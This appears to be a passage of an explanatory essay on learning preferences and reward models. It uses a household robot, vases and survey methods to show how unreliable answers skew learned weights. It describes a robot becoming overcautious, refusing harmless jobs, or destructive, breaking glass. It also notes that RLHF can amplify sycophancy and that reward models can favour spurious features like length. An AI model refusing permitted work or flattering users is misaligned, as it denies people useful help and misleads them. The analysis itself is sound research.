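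Horter and colleagues also trained a version in which another language model estimated how likely each label was to be biased, and the learner gave suspect labels less weight. This raised the score to 67.6%, but the gain was at most one percentage point for the four biases that the judging model could barely recognize. These results support the contrast between the naive and informed learners, but the researchers simulated the biased labels and knew the better answer to every question, which nobody does for questions about white vases.

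*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) makes a related point mathematically about sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. It analyses the reward that a learner would reach with unlimited data and model capacity. If the people who rate responses favour those that agree with them, this reward favours agreement too, so collecting more ratings from the same people would not remove the bias.

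### Needless caution and broken glass

A wrong split of the weights matters only if it changes what the robot does. Suppose the owner minds only breakage, but unreliable answers have moved δ points from breakage to colour, so w_b = 10 − δ and w_c = δ. The robot now refuses a harmless colour change, such as unwrapping a white vase, whenever the gain is less than δ, and the owner loses that gain. It also breaks blue glass whenever the gain is more than 10 − δ, and she loses 10 minus the gain.

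For a small convenience worth 1, the results are:

| Points moved to colour | Refuses the harmless colour change? | Breaks the blue glass vase? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (informed learner) | No | No |
| 5 (nobody asked) | Yes, a loss of 1 | No |
| 9.9 (naive learner) | Yes, a loss of 1 | Yes, a loss of 9 |

When the shortcut gains little, a moderate error only makes the robot overcautious, and a severe error is needed to make it destructive. When the gain is larger, the robot can become destructive without being overcautious. With an even split and a shortcut worth 6, it accepts the harmless colour change but also smashes the vase, for a loss of 4.

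A learned penalty can predict people's objections well and still cause harm when a robot optimizes against it. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a learned reward as a mixture of what people really accept and a spurious part, and gives an example in which the reward looks predictive in training but acting on it lowers true acceptance. The naive learner's penalty has the same problem. It predicts every objection in the first house, but a robot that has to choose between unwrapping white porcelain and breaking blue glass will break the glass, because the penalty is 9.9 for unwrapping the porcelain and only 0.1 for breaking the glass.

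Breaking a vase loses the robot's owner 9 points, as much as refusing nine harmless jobs worth 1 point each. Frequent refusals can therefore do more harm than occasional breakage. A robot that refuses one such job every day loses her 365 points a year, far more than a robot that breaks one vase in that time.

That sum leaves out what happens after each mistake. If the robot refuses to unwrap a vase, the owner can do it herself, but she can't restore a broken one. She will notice a broken vase and complain, though, which gives the designer a chance to correct the weights. If the robot takes longer routes for years to avoid a colour she doesn't mind, she may never find out, and the mistake may go uncorrected.

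## How can a designer detect unreliable answers and reduce them?

The informed learner was given the share of people who object to a white vase merely because it is strange. A real designer has to measure that share, or ask questions in ways that reduce it.

### Look for a real vase first

The best substitute for an impossible state is a possible one with the same contrast. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) state in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that every combination of the features must have some chance of appearing in the data. Separating features that are strongly but not perfectly correlated still takes a great deal of data. A designer can meet the condition by showing the owner a blue glass vase or a white porcelain one, without asking her to imagine anything impossible.

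The designer still has to be careful about whom he asks. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask an AI system technical questions, get answers full of jargon, and like jargon more than other people do. A learner that ignores who gave the ratings may infer that everybody likes jargon. Similarly, people who own white porcelain will probably say that white is fine, because they bought it. The designer should show every owner the same real vases, or assign the vases to owners at random.

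The designer has to search for real objects, and these also differ in other ways. Glass, for example, breaks into sharper pieces than clay. Several imperfect cases are therefore better than one. If the owner doesn't care whether a jug, a bowl and a porcelain vase are white, she is unlikely to care whether a fourth object is white.

### Give the white vase a history

When no real case exists, the designer can use a story to explain how the state could have come about: "Suppose the potter had offered your vase in blue and in white, and your aunt had chosen the white one." The owner then doesn't have to work out who painted the vase. The designer can change the last colour to describe the blue vase, so the two versions still differ in one feature.

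Steiner and colleagues added details for a similar reason in their survey on fair pay. They wanted to test education and industry, but they also gave each invented employee an occupation and an age, because people usually explain differences in pay by occupation. They assumed the extra realism would make answers more reliable.

Such details can themselves affect what people say. Steiner and colleagues also named their employees, using one name for each occupation, and realized only after the survey that this pairing could distort the answers. Some of the names, such as Weber (weaver), suggest a trade. The researchers think the effect was negligible, but mentioning an aunt could matter more than a surname, because an owner who was fond of her aunt may accept anything the aunt chose. The designer can test for this with a second story, in which the potter ran out of blue. If the owner accepts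 white in one story but not in the other, the story is affecting her answer.

Steiner and colleagues also had each respondent fill in her own details and name a fair income for herself before judging the invented employees by comparison. Similarly, a vase owner could first rate a breakage she remembers and then rate the white vase relative to it. She would then be less likely to rate ornaments on one scale and accidents on another.

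### Ask twice, and ask in reverse

Repeating a question takes little time and shows how much of the variation in people's answers is random. For *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) collected new answers to eight published surveys in which people choose between two profiles. At the end, they repeated the first choice with the left and right profiles swapped. Only moments had passed, but people picked the same profile 77% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected if they had chosen at random.

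Their correction assumes that each person has a true preference and reports the opposite with probability τ, independently each time. Two answers agree if both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − τ)² + τ² = 1 − 2τ(1 − τ)

If 75% of the repeated answers agree, τ is about 15%. It is lower than 25% because a single wrong answer is enough to make a pair disagree. The true share of people who object then follows from the reported share:

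true share = (reported share − τ) / (1 − 2τ)

Suppose that 60 of 100 owners object to the white vase, and 75 of the 100 give the same answer when the designer asks again. The corrected share is (0.60 − 0.146)/0.707, or about 64%. The correction always moves a share away from 50%, because random mistakes pull every share towards it.

Now suppose that none of these owners minds white, and that the ones who object are picturing a repainting. The true share is then zero, and the correction has moved the estimate further from it. Clayton and colleagues acknowledge in a supplement that people who always answered against their own preferences would be as consistent as people who never made a mistake. They dismiss this possibility because few people would deliberately answer that way, which is reasonable for surveys about political candidates. But an owner who makes the same mistake every time produces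 the same data without intending to.

The correction also assumes that people do not answer the repeated question from memory. None of the 9,472 people in the surveys reported noticing the repetition, but they saw tables comparing two candidates on many attributes, which are easier to forget than a question about one's own vase turning white. If owners repeat their earlier answers from memory, agreement will be too high and τ too low.

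A robot that serves a single household can't use the method, because one repeated question gives only one agreement or disagreement. Clayton and colleagues suggest at least a hundred observations for each estimate. They also found that some groups of people were more consistent than others, so a designer who compares groups needs a separate τ for each. When they corrected the differences between groups in the eight surveys, about 82% grew, 12% shrank and 5% changed sign.

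Clayton and colleagues' experiments also bear on whether people contradict themselves more on strange cases, which the studies of odd profiles left open. In one experiment, 474 people chose between candidates whose positions either fitted their party or clashed with it, such as a Republican who supports abortion rights, and chose again a week later. Across this and other experiments, the researchers found no systematic evidence that such clashes made people less consistent. Only highly artificial designs had an effect, and it was too small to matter in real surveys. These results are encouraging, but a Republican who supports abortion rights is far less strange than a vase that breaks without changing colour.

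Short questions get more consistent answers. Over a week, people repeated 79.5% of their choices between candidates but 87% to 97% of their answers to ordinary questions about party and policy. A query about a single feature is more like the ordinary questions.

To detect an owner who says "yes" to everything, the designer should ask "Would you object if the vase were white?" and later "Would it be all right if the vase were white?", because repeating the same wording can't reveal the habit. If the owner says "yes" both times, the answers contradict each other and the designer can't tell whether the owner minds white. The owner may have been careless, or the wording alone may have changed the answer, as the framing experiments show it can. In either case, the designer should not set w_c from one version of the question.

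### "Don't know" and "why?"

A designer who allows only "yes" and "no" will get answers from people who have no opinion, as Bishop's survey about a fictitious law showed. The designer can add two other answers, "I have no opinion" and "I can't picture this". The second is a sign that the question or the picture needs improving.

The designer then has to decide what the missing answers mean. Suppose that 40 of 100 owners object, 25 do not and 35 have no opinion. If he drops the 35, the share who object is 40 out of 65, or 62%, which assumes that the 35 would have split like the others. Without that assumption, the share could be anywhere from 40% to 75%. If "no opinion" means that they wouldn't mind either way, 40% is right. Offering a "no opinion" option also reduces the sample, and some owners will choose it just to finish sooner.

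Owners who do object can say why. Someone who replies "I'd want to know who painted it" has shown that she objects to the oddness. The designer can then tell her that nobody painted it and ask again. If she no longer objects, he has good reason to set w_c to zero.

A designer should collect reasons early. Clayton and colleagues recommend "cognitive debriefing", in which researchers give a draft survey to a few people, then go back through it and ask what they understood each question to mean. The researchers then revise the questions and repeat the process. Five or six owners would probably be enough to reveal the repainting problem before the designer collected a hundred misleading answers.

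An owner's explanation is better evidence of what influenced her answer than of what didn't. People in the repeated surveys explained their choices in their own words and never mentioned the repetition, but they may have noticed it and not thought it worth mentioning. An owner who dislikes how an edited picture looks may instead say that white doesn't suit the room, because that is easier to put into words.

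### An oddly coloured wall

A designer can check answers without relying on the owner's explanation by asking a control question about a change that is as strange as the white vase but that nobody should mind. For example, the designer could ask whether she would object if the cellar wall behind her boiler were purple. If people object to the wall as often as to the vase, strangeness alone could explain both results.

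Suppose the designer asks 100 owners about the white vase, and 60 object. He asks another 100 about the wall, and 55 object. These figures are also invented.

difference = 0.60 − 0.55 = 0.05

standard error = √(0.60 × 0.40/100 + 0.55 × 0.45/100) ≈ 0.07

95% interval = 0.05 ± 1.96 × 0.07, or about −9 to 19 percentage points

The interval includes zero, but a difference of 19 points would also fit the data, so he has not shown whether colour matters. Without the wall, he would have seen only that most owners object to white.

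The designer would need about 750 owners in each group for the confidence interval around an observed difference of 5 points to just exclude zero. Asking the same people both questions requires fewer owners. If 15 of 100 owners object only to the vase, 10 object only to the wall and the other 75 treat both alike, the interval narrows to about −5 to 15 points. One answer may then influence the other, so the designer should vary the order of the questions.

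The control's 55% estimates how many people object to something merely because it is odd, which is the rate missing from the Bayesian example. Subtracting it from the share who object to white may understate how many owners mind the colour, because some of them may also object to anything odd. If the two causes are independent and a share m of owners minds white, then 0.45 × (1 − m) of owners object for neither reason. That share is 0.40 in the data, so m is about 11%, rather than the 5% that subtraction gives.

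This method works only if the wall is as strange as the vase and otherwise harmless. Some people care about the colour of their walls, even in the cellar, and a vase may have sentimental value, which a wall lacks, that makes its owner suspicious of a change. The designer can have a separate group rate the strangeness of several changes and pick those that match the vase. He should use more than one. If 55% of owners object to the purple wall but only 20% object to an equally strange purple flowerpot, he has no single rate to subtract.

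A designer can also include questions whose answers he can check. Steiner and colleagues asked people what each invented employee would really earn, as well as what would be fair, and planned to compare the estimated pay gap between men and women with official records. Similarly, a designer could ask an owner how much she minded an accident she complained about last month, and compare her answer with the complaint.

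### Counting odd cases for less

Survey researchers can also exclude unrealistic combinations. *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, by Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014), gives a framework for doing this, in which they compare two values of a feature only where both can occur. If every doctor in a survey has a degree, for instance, they compare doctors with cleaners only among people with degrees. This assumes that the researcher doesn't need the excluded cases. With the vase, nothing would be left to compare, because an intact one is always blue and a broken one always shows white.

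In *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis* (2022), de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai weight each combination of features by how common it is in the population the researcher cares about. Suppose the color white adds 3 points to people's objection to a broken vase, because of the splinters on the carpet, but nothing to their objection to an intact one. A survey with equal numbers of intact and broken vases gives an average effect of 1.5. If 99 of every 100 vases in people's homes are intact, the weighted average is 0.03. The method assumes that the researcher knows how common each combination is. It also assumes that people answer truthfully about all of them, because weighting changes which cases the average describes without correcting any answers.

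Giving odd cases less weight can still help a learner that fits the penalty by least squares, which means choosing the w_b and w_c that minimize the total squared error. Suppose the true values are w_b = 10 and w_c = 0, and the owner adds 5 to every answer about an impossible state because it is strange. She then gives 10 for her real broken vase, 5 for the intact white one and 15 for the broken one that is blue all over.

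If the designer asks only about the intact white vase, the even split of 5 and 5 fits both her answers perfectly. Giving the odd answer less weight makes no difference, because there is no error to trade off. If he asks about both impossible vases, no pair of weights fits all three answers, and the result depends on how much the odd ones count:

| Weight of each odd answer (the real one counts as 1) | w_b | w_c |
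|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.1 | 10.2 | 0.2 |
| Almost 0 | 10 | 0 |

The last row is exactly right because strangeness raised both odd answers equally. If it had added 5 to the answer for the white vase and 1 to the answer for the broken blue one, the same method would give 8 and 2. That is still much better than the even split, and the method requires one more question.

### Ignoring what no feature explains

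The learner itself can also decide when to discount a person's input. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) presents an early method for a robot arm that people correct by pushing it. Suppose a person wants the arm to stay farther from her body, but the robot's only feature is its distance from the table. If her push happens to lower the arm a little, an ordinary learner infers that she wants it closer to the table.

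Bobu and colleagues compare her push with the smallest push that would have had the same effect on the features the robot knows. If she pushed mostly sideways, she was probably trying to change something else. Their estimate of how well the known features explain her push is

β̂ = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

where u is her push, u* is the smallest sufficient push and k is the number of directions in which she could push. With k = 2, a push of squared size 5 gives β̂ = 10 if 4.9 would have been enough, but only 0.25 if 1 would have been enough. The robot learns less from pushes with a low β̂, and nothing if it is certain that a push had some other purpose.

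The method assumes that people push efficiently when they correct something the robot can represent. In a test with 12 people, β̂ was significantly higher when the robot had a feature for what they were correcting. The 2020 study in which a robot learned to avoid a laptop continued this work with demonstrations as well as pushes. Horter and colleagues applied a related idea to language models by giving less weight to labels that a second model flagged as possibly biased.

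This kind of discounting would miss the objection to a single white vase, because the learner has a feature for colour and w_c = 5 explains the answer perfectly. The learner fails to explain the objection only when it must also fit other answers, such as the 15 for the broken blue vase and the 10 for the real one. A learner could treat that conflict as a sign that it lacks a feature, and keep its old weights until the designer has identified the missing one. But it would then also ignore real preferences for which it has no feature, such as the owner's wish that her belongings stay as they are.

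### Letting a language model write the pairs

Recent work on reward models, which score a language model's answers, often avoids asking people about altered cases at all. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, start from about 60,000 pairs of answers that already have preference labels. Their method, called Crome, adds two kinds of pair:

- A language model lists five qualities that should matter, such as accuracy, and rewrites answers to be better or worse in one of them. The label follows from the instruction, so an answer that the model has made less accurate counts as worse.
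- The researchers attach two existing answers to an unrelated question and label them a tie, since neither answers it.

The unrelated question serves much the same purpose as the purple wall. A reward model is rewarding length if it still gives a higher score to the longer of two irrelevant answers.

In the main experiment, Crome raised accuracy from 81.2% to 87.8% on a standard test and from 60.0% to 72.7% on a test that adds harmless changes such as paraphrases. On new pairs from the original dataset, accuracy fell slightly, from 74.6% to 74.0%. A designer who tested only on such pairs would have seen no benefit, just as a designer who tests only in the first house can't tell whether the learner has split the weights correctly.

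Srivastava and colleagues also prove, for a simplified model, that training on such rewrites recovers the features that matter even when there are many spurious ones. The proof assumes that changing a feature that matters never changes a spurious one. The vase violates this assumption, because breaking it exposes the white. The researchers recognize that real rewrites can change spurious features too, and the ties are meant to deal with this. But a tie under an unrelated question is like a tie between two vases in a rubbish skip, where the owner minds neither breakage nor colour. A learner could still conclude that both matter in her living room.

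The accuracy of the labels depends on the quality of the rewrites. The checks that Srivastava and colleagues describe are automated. Their main filter keeps pairs for which an earlier reward model's prediction is uncertain or differs from the label, because those pairs are the most useful for training. The filter is not designed to find wrong labels, and a mislabelled pair would often pass, since a good reward model's prediction would differ from the wrong label.

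In *UNMASK* (2026), which looks for spurious features in text classifiers, a graduate-level reviewer checked 100 rewritten texts that an automatic evaluator had accepted. The original label was still correct for 94, and the unwanted feature was gone from 98. That is a good result, but it comes from a single reviewer and from tasks with agreed categories. *DynaCF* (2026) reduces the risk of errors by using simple substitutions and fixed rules instead of free rewriting.

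Other checks are less informative than they seem. In *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), a panel of language models scores an AI agent's actions, and two people audit some of the resulting preferences. The reported kappa of 0.71 to 0.86 measures how much the two people agreed with each other beyond chance, so both could still have disagreed with the panel.

A compromise is to use people's answers to guide the models. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people verify a small set of "gold" labels, and language models use it to produce many more "silver" ones. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) compares ways to remove or reverse suspect labels afterwards. One method trains reward models on the data and measures how far they score the preferred option above the rejected one. It then treats the labels with the smallest gaps as wrong, up to a fixed percentage, starting with those that the models contradict.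 If the designer sets the percentage too high, the method also discards or reverses labels for pairs that the models score about equally, such as a white vase and a blue one whose owner doesn't care about colour. The designer then loses pairs that show that colour is irrelevant.

None of these methods can show whether a particular owner minds a white vase. A language model can estimate what most people would say, which may be a sensible starting point for a robot that has no information about her. The model may be more useful for writing questions for the owner to answer. It could suggest fifty harmless changes as odd as the white vase, or word one question in ten ways.
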